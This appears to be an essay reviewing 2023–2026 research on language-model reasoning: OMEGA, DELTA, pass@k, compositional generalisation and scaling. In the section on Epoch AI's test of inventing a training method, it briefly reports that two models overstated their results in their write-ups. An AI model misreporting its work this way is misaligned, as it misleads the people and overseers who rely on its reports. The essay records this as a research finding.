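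| Kind | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

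In the compositional example, factoring both polynomials shows that they share the factor x² + 1. In the transformative example, listing cases becomes unmanageable, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

Sun and colleagues first gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) problems of rising difficulty. Accuracy fell from near the maximum towards zero as the problems got harder, and more attempts helped only up to a certain difficulty. On one family of letter-counting problems, allowing up to 32 attempts raised success to nearly 100% at low difficulty, but success stayed at zero at the sixth level. Yet a standard program needs to keep track of only 36 states to solve the example they give.

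Sun and colleagues also examined the written steps of DeepSeek-R1. At the lowest difficulty, about 38% of its wrong responses had contained the right answer before the model changed it. The models made relatively few errors at this level, but they report similar trends at higher levels. Checking can therefore change right answers to wrong ones as well as correct mistakes, and the 2023 formula would have to account for both.

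Another result fits poorly with the 2023 idea that accumulated slips cause the failures. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses to problems about the rank of a matrix, which a fixed method can solve. As the problems got harder, calculation fell from about 65% of the text to below 40%, and guesses about the answer took up a larger share. The remaining calculations were more accurate. The model seems to have failed because it stopped doing the steps, although another model, o4-mini, labelled the responses and may have made mistakes.

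The second half of the study used reinforcement learning on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 1,000 training problems in each setting. Dziri (2025) reports average gains of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones in *OMEGA*, her summary for Ai2. The logic grid puzzles, a task from her 2023 paper, improved most. Accuracy rose from about 30% by 61 points on familiar puzzles and 53 on harder ones. In 2023, GPT-3 fine-tuned on such puzzles had failed on larger ones. The models and the sizes differ, but the contrast suggests that the training method matters a great deal.

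Gains were much smaller on other tasks. In geometry, they were 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. For highest common factors, training on the first two levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, and even training on the first four left accuracy on the fifth at 3%.

Training raised accuracy on one component, a problem about rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points from 13%, but most problems that combined skills gained little or nothing. Those that joined common factors with polynomial roots did not improve. Two pairs of closely related skills were exceptions, gaining 7.5 and 15 points, but the gains shrank when the researchers swapped in other skills.

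On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On matrix rank, the model had scored 70% on the unfamiliar problems before training, and training lowered its accuracy by 30 points. Practice on the familiar method apparently displaced an approach that had worked better.

Dziri concluded that the models "haven't fully internalized the underlying algorithms" and had learned patterns at particular levels of difficulty. She granted that reinforcement learning is highly effective on known types of problem, a more favourable judgement than any in her 2023 paper. The results on increasing difficulty support her fairly well for the models of early 2025. The case about combining skills and finding new strategies is weaker, because it rests on short training runs of two models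 with about 7 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues did not run those two tests on the four stronger models. Dziri also cited research in which Qwen models gained more than 10 points from random or incorrect rewards, so reinforcement learning on Qwen may not be typical.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Dziri also cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that researchers at Apple released in the same month as *OMEGA*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger, and reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain size. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

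Critics objected that the test caused part of the collapse. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. A model that has to list every move can reach its output limit even if it knows the method. The paper also included a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution when six or more pairs must cross in a boat that holds three, so it is unfair to count a model's failure to solve it as an error.

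Both objections are right about the cases they cover, but they don't explain failures on smaller, solvable puzzles. *OMEGA* is better evidence because Sun and colleagues checked that their problems fitted within the models' output limits and computed an answer to each one. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, also mentions evidence that models reason unreliably even when they have the algorithm and enough computation to run it.

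In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong" and attributed them to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but he offered no new measurements and added that it would be interesting to revisit the old ones. He has an obvious interest in defending OpenAI's models, but the multiplication results of June 2026 make his claim plausible. *OMEGA* also tested models from early 2025, so its scores don't show what current models can do.

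Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks Apple's researchers found the limit of the models' training, which he calls the "inference horizon", and that newer models have extended it mostly without learning the underlying algorithms. If he is right, a model could pass every test of a given size and still fail a larger one. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

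### Whether the written steps cause the answers

Most of this debate treats a model's written steps as a record of how it reached the answer. Admirers of the models point to convincing derivations, while Dziri's team has used mistakes and reversals in the text to diagnose failures. Both interpretations are weaker if the steps have little to do with the answer.

Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that raise this doubt. In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley measured how much each step affected open reasoning models'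 answers to mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect, and removing half of them barely hurt performance.

The last result also implies that a good part of the text did affect the answers. We should expect some steps to have no effect, because DeepSeek-R1 often kept checking after it had found the solution, in algebra for up to 3,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words). A step that confirms a correct answer may not change it, just as a person's second check usually doesn't.

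The dots are stranger, but they fit the theory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited amount in sequence unless it writes steps. Dots give it more places to work in parallel, but they cannot carry the result of one step to the next, because every dot is the same. They should therefore help on problems that split into independent parts. They should fail on long chains in which each step needs the previous result, so the content of the written steps has to matter there.

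Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the written words work like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a useful continuation more likely regardless of what they mean. The hypothesis would explain why wrong steps can precede right answers, but it explains less convincingly the long running totals that GPT-5 kept in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. A model may recall that 63 + 28 = 91, but it is very unlikely to have seen the running totals for a long, arbitrary list of numbers.

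## Learning new algorithms and the case for scaling, late 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning clearly raises a model's scores on the kinds of problem it practises, but it's less clear why. The model may have learned a procedure it could not carry out before, or it may have been able to solve such problems all along, though rarely, and now does so more often. The difference matters for Dziri's view because in the second case the original training text still determines what the model can do.

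### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to tell these two cases apart with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem that looks too hard for it.

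Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

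Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Given 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 (the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts) falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

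A model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the written solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid solution. They concluded that a model's reasoning abilities after reinforcement learning "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

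This conclusion is too general. If a base model can already solve nearly every problem on a test in enough attempts, training has no room to improve its pass@k. To test whether reinforcement learning can teach something new, researchers need problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

### DELTA

Dziri helped to run such a test in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a project she and Dawn Song jointly advised. The paper appeared in September, three months after *OMEGA*. The team built DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped so that those in the same family call for similar methods.

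Some of the families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for it, so no model could have seen programs in this language during training. The language has two kinds of machine. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour at the back. Sun and colleagues compare the language to a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that can read only at one end of its tape and write only at the other.

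In the main experiment, a model had to write factories that accept any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After 12,800 failures, we can be fairly confident that its success rate was below one in 4,000.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on these problems. The method compares several attempts at the same problem, here 16, and makes the better ones more likely, so the model learns nothing when all 16 score zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test. But the few successes were enough to start a second stage, which rewarded only programs that passed every test. For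 about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did. Then the model suddenly found a method that worked, and it eventually solved all the test problems.

This is the grokking that Dziri's team waited for but did not see with GPT-3 in 2023, though this time the model learned from rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating examples. It is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more likely, because the model's success rate started too low for that to describe what happened well.

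However, the researchers did a lot to make the discovery possible. They chose the partial rewards, and the same training method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where no program ever passed every test. They also tried replacing the partial rewards with practice on easier families. Practice at recognising patterns on the tape led to near mastery of the target problems, but about equally difficult practice at reading the tape as a binary number did not help.

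### Which skills transferred

The factory test problems were new to the model but belonged to the family it had practised. To see how far a skill can travel, Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment with the same model, in which it wrote programs to calculate where bouncing balls will be at a given time. It trained on 6,000 basic problems covering six skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. They then tested it on other problems:

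| Test problems | Share of programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy tier, slightly harder than training | 50–75% |
| Medium tier | 15–50% |
| Hard tier | under 10% |
| Two practised skills combined, such as gravity in a moving container | 60–70% |
| Problems that need a new kind of solution, such as perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

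The decline with difficulty and the failure on new kinds of solution look much like those in *OMEGA*. The big difference is in combining skills, where Sun and colleagues had found little or no gain in *OMEGA*. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can merge two pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems required a new reasoning step. This is plausible, since one program can contain both code for gravity and code for a moving container, but someone who knows how to factor a polynomial may not realize that factoring is the way to find a common divisor.

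Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), among the few critics to answer *OMEGA* directly, offer another explanation in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They argue that *OMEGA*'s training gave the model no incentive to combine skills. In their own experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 invented functions that transform strings of text, each with a meaningless name. The model then had to predict the result of applying several in a row. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero for chains of three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, even though the test chains used functions absent from that stage of training. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same pairs helped very little.

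This seriously weakens *OMEGA*'s pessimistic conclusion about combining skills. But practising skills separately doesn't fully explain *OMEGA*'s result, because the bouncing-ball model also practised its skills separately and still combined them. The accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' model also halved when chains grew from three functions to four, so it had not learned to chain functions reliably.

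In June 2025 Dziri concluded in *OMEGA* that reinforcement learning left models without the underlying algorithms. By September she had co-authored a paper saying that it "can indeed discover strategies the base model could not execute". The second paper doesn't retract the first, but it makes several of the earlier results harder to interpret, because the *OMEGA* training runs were short and a model that shows no progress after a short run may be in the middle of a plateau. The *OMEGA* result that holds up best is the models' failure to find new kinds of solution, because the same failure appeared in a different subject with a different model.

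### What the model needs to know beforehand

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, largely reconcile these findings with those of Yue and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. They first trained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then raised the models' single-attempt accuracy on such problems but did not improve pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

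The result was different when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally. Pass@128 rose on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than anything in either stage of training. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. They found that the gains disappeared if the practice problems were far too hard. Reinforcement learning carried skills over to a new setting when problems about that setting made up 1% of the first training stage, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

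This is cleaner evidence than *OMEGA* or DELTA, which both started from models whose original training data nobody outside the companies knows. It contradicts the idea that a trained model can only solve problems as long as those it has seen. It also suggests the choice of practice problems matters a great deal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusions, since training matched to what the model could nearly do often raised pass@k for both small and large k.

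The best recent evidence for Dziri's view comes from *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026). Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, an output of 3 could come from 3 or 8. A solver can work backwards through the function, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole inputs and test them.

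After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 90% on functions it had not seen and used derivation in 85% of its responses. But on three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. When the input and output had different lengths, which never happened in training, accuracy dropped to 6%. In most failures, the model kept listing possible digits until it ran out of space. It had a correct method but stopped using it when the problem became unfamiliar, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the larger matrices in *OMEGA*.

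Pang and Wang then mixed in practice on functions for which each output has exactly one input. These were less like the test problems and not clearly harder, yet the model now used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and solved many more of them. Pang and Wang attribute this to there being only one answer to find, which makes working backwards more certain and guessing less likely to succeed. So Dziri is right that a model can do well in training without acquiring a method it will apply generally. But Pang and Wang remedied this by changing the practice problems while keeping the same 7-billion-parameter transformer.

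### The case for scaling

Most people who expect language models to keep improving are answering a broader suspicion, rather than Dziri in particular. The suspicion is that the models' abilities are shallow and that progress will stop without a fundamental breakthrough. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, is a useful statement of their case because its author had taken that suspicion seriously. In June 2024 eggsyntax had listed the three best pieces of evidence against general reasoning in language models. By November, after the release of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, all three looked weaker.

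One was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The best earlier model had solved 57.6% of the problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. On a disguised version, which keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words, earlier models had solved at most 4.3% and o1-preview solved 52.8%. The second was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. o1-preview scored 21.2% on it, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The third was a paper on planning and scheduling that turned out to be full of errors.

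Such posts generally argue that long tasks are hard for models mainly because small errors accumulate, so even a modest fall in the error rate lets a model finish much longer tasks. A model that thinks for longer can also notice a mistake and go back, so it doesn't need to be perfect at each step. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects half its errors at the next step, the ceiling on its accuracy in the 2023 formula is 98%. No task length should then be a permanent barrier. Another part of the argument is that sceptics have a poor record. In the comments, eggsyntax pointed out that people who thought language models only learned shallow statistics had predicted that no such model would ever complete "Three plus five equals", and had made many similar predictions that usually failed soon afterwards.

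One commenter added that people are also bad at general reasoning when they answer quickly. Most people's first answer to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about cards, is wrong. If such mistakes don't show that people are incapable of reasoning, the same goes for a language model's quick mistakes. This is a fair reply to the 2023 experiments in which GPT-4 had to answer immediately, although GPT-3 also failed when it wrote out its steps.

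The argument about failed predictions is good evidence that models will keep improving, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The jump in Blocksworld scores from 4.3% to 52.8% is hard to explain if the model only recognises familiar wording. But someone who fully understood the puzzle wouldn't lose nearly half their accuracy when the words changed. Similarly, Quanta Magazine describes research at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on a collection of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

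*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveyed such weaknesses and found that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple situations. Song told the journalist Owen Hughes, in *Not how you build a digital mind*, that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". That may well be true, but a survey of failures in existing models can't establish it. Researchers would have to show that the failures stay the same as models grow.

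A commenter on the LessWrong post had offered a new mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI as a test of the optimists' position. No model scored above 5–10% on it. eggsyntax replied that this was unsurprising and defended the more limited claim that o1-preview had undermined the strongest evidence against any general reasoning in language models.

### Open problems in mathematics

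Reasoning models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Olympiad problems have known answers. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one shot.

Nobody had solved this problem before, so the model can't have copied a solution from its training data. It may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which techniques to use and how to fit them together. Doing that is compositional reasoning. If it also counts as pattern matching, the term is so broad that it no longer implies a limit on what models can do.

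When people and AI work together, it is harder to tell how much of the reasoning was the model's. The magazine also mentions that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. A rediscovered solution is weaker evidence than a new one, because it may have been in the training data. It also matters whether a person or the model chose the approach, because that step is the most likely to need a new kind of solution, and the models in *OMEGA* and DELTA failed when a problem needed one.

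Checking software also makes successes harder to interpret. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that ordinary software often guides and verifies what the best reasoning models produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checker can reject a wrong step and the model can try again, so a finished proof can be free of errors however many the model made along the way. A checked proof therefore doesn't measure how often a model makes mistakes when nothing corrects it, as Dziri's multiplication experiments did. Still, a checker only establishes whether a step is valid. It doesn't suggest the next one, and random attempts would never produce a long proof.

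The unit distance result seems to avoid both difficulties. The model needed only one attempt, and Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that it didn't use Lean, saying that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can judge the proof but not how the model found it.

A single solved problem also resembles a success at pass@k with an unknown k, because models' failures on other open problems are not all reported. A success rate over a fixed list of open problems would be more informative.

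Systematic reasoning, in Dziri's sense, requires a procedure that works on every instance. Solving a famous open problem is remarkable but doesn't meet that standard. Hardly any mathematician would meet it on open problems either, so it is more useful to compare models with people on tasks where people succeed and models don't.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried one such task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to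 invent.

These failures fit what Dziri and her colleagues found about new kinds of solution, but they come from only one, unusually demanding task. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while most ideas that human researchers try do not. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often a skilled researcher with the same budget would match that method.

Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. A proof is either valid or invalid, and in Lean a model can check every step with little compute. Whether a new training method works is much less clear-cut, and each experiment costs money. The model in DELTA made its breakthrough only after the researchers gave it credit for partial success. Kambhampati similarly argues in Quanta Magazine that reasoning models improve steadily at code and mathematics because the answers can be checked, so they can "stitch together"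 something plausible without having learned a general way to reason.

### What "scale alone" means

Dziri has said that scale alone may not produce robust reasoning. The progress of 2026 could refute her only if scale was responsible for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

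For comparison, a commenter on the 2024 LessWrong post guessed that the base model behind o1 took at most about 10²⁶ operations to train. The guess concerns another company's model and may be wrong. But if it is roughly right, models have improved a great deal since 2024 without a large increase in the computation used to train each one.

Dziri's claim holds up well if "scale alone" means training the same kind of model in the same way with more parameters, data or computation. In a small-scale example from DELTA, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 100% because the researchers changed the rewards. Running the original training for longer had achieved nothing.

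But few of the optimists mean this by scaling. When eggsyntax wrote of language models "scaling straight to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), the forecasts in the post explicitly allowed for tools and software built around the model. o1 depended on a new kind of training. But eggsyntax denied that substantial further breakthroughs would be necessary. Dziri and eggsyntax could both be right if training keeps improving, since larger models might not be enough on their own but the current approach could still reach AGI.

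Algorithms also can't be completely separated from computation. Once OpenAI had a way to train o1 with rewards, more of that training improved the model, so a new method can make additional computation useful. Researchers also use computation to discover better methods. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for the results.

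Dziri's research has moved in this direction. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues warned that adding training data for each known failure might hide deeper weaknesses, and DELTA then tested different ways of training. She gave her latest known talk on the subject, *Understanding and Improving Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Dziri, 2026), at a workshop on compositional learning on 10 July 2026, two months after OpenAI's model had solved the unit distance problem.
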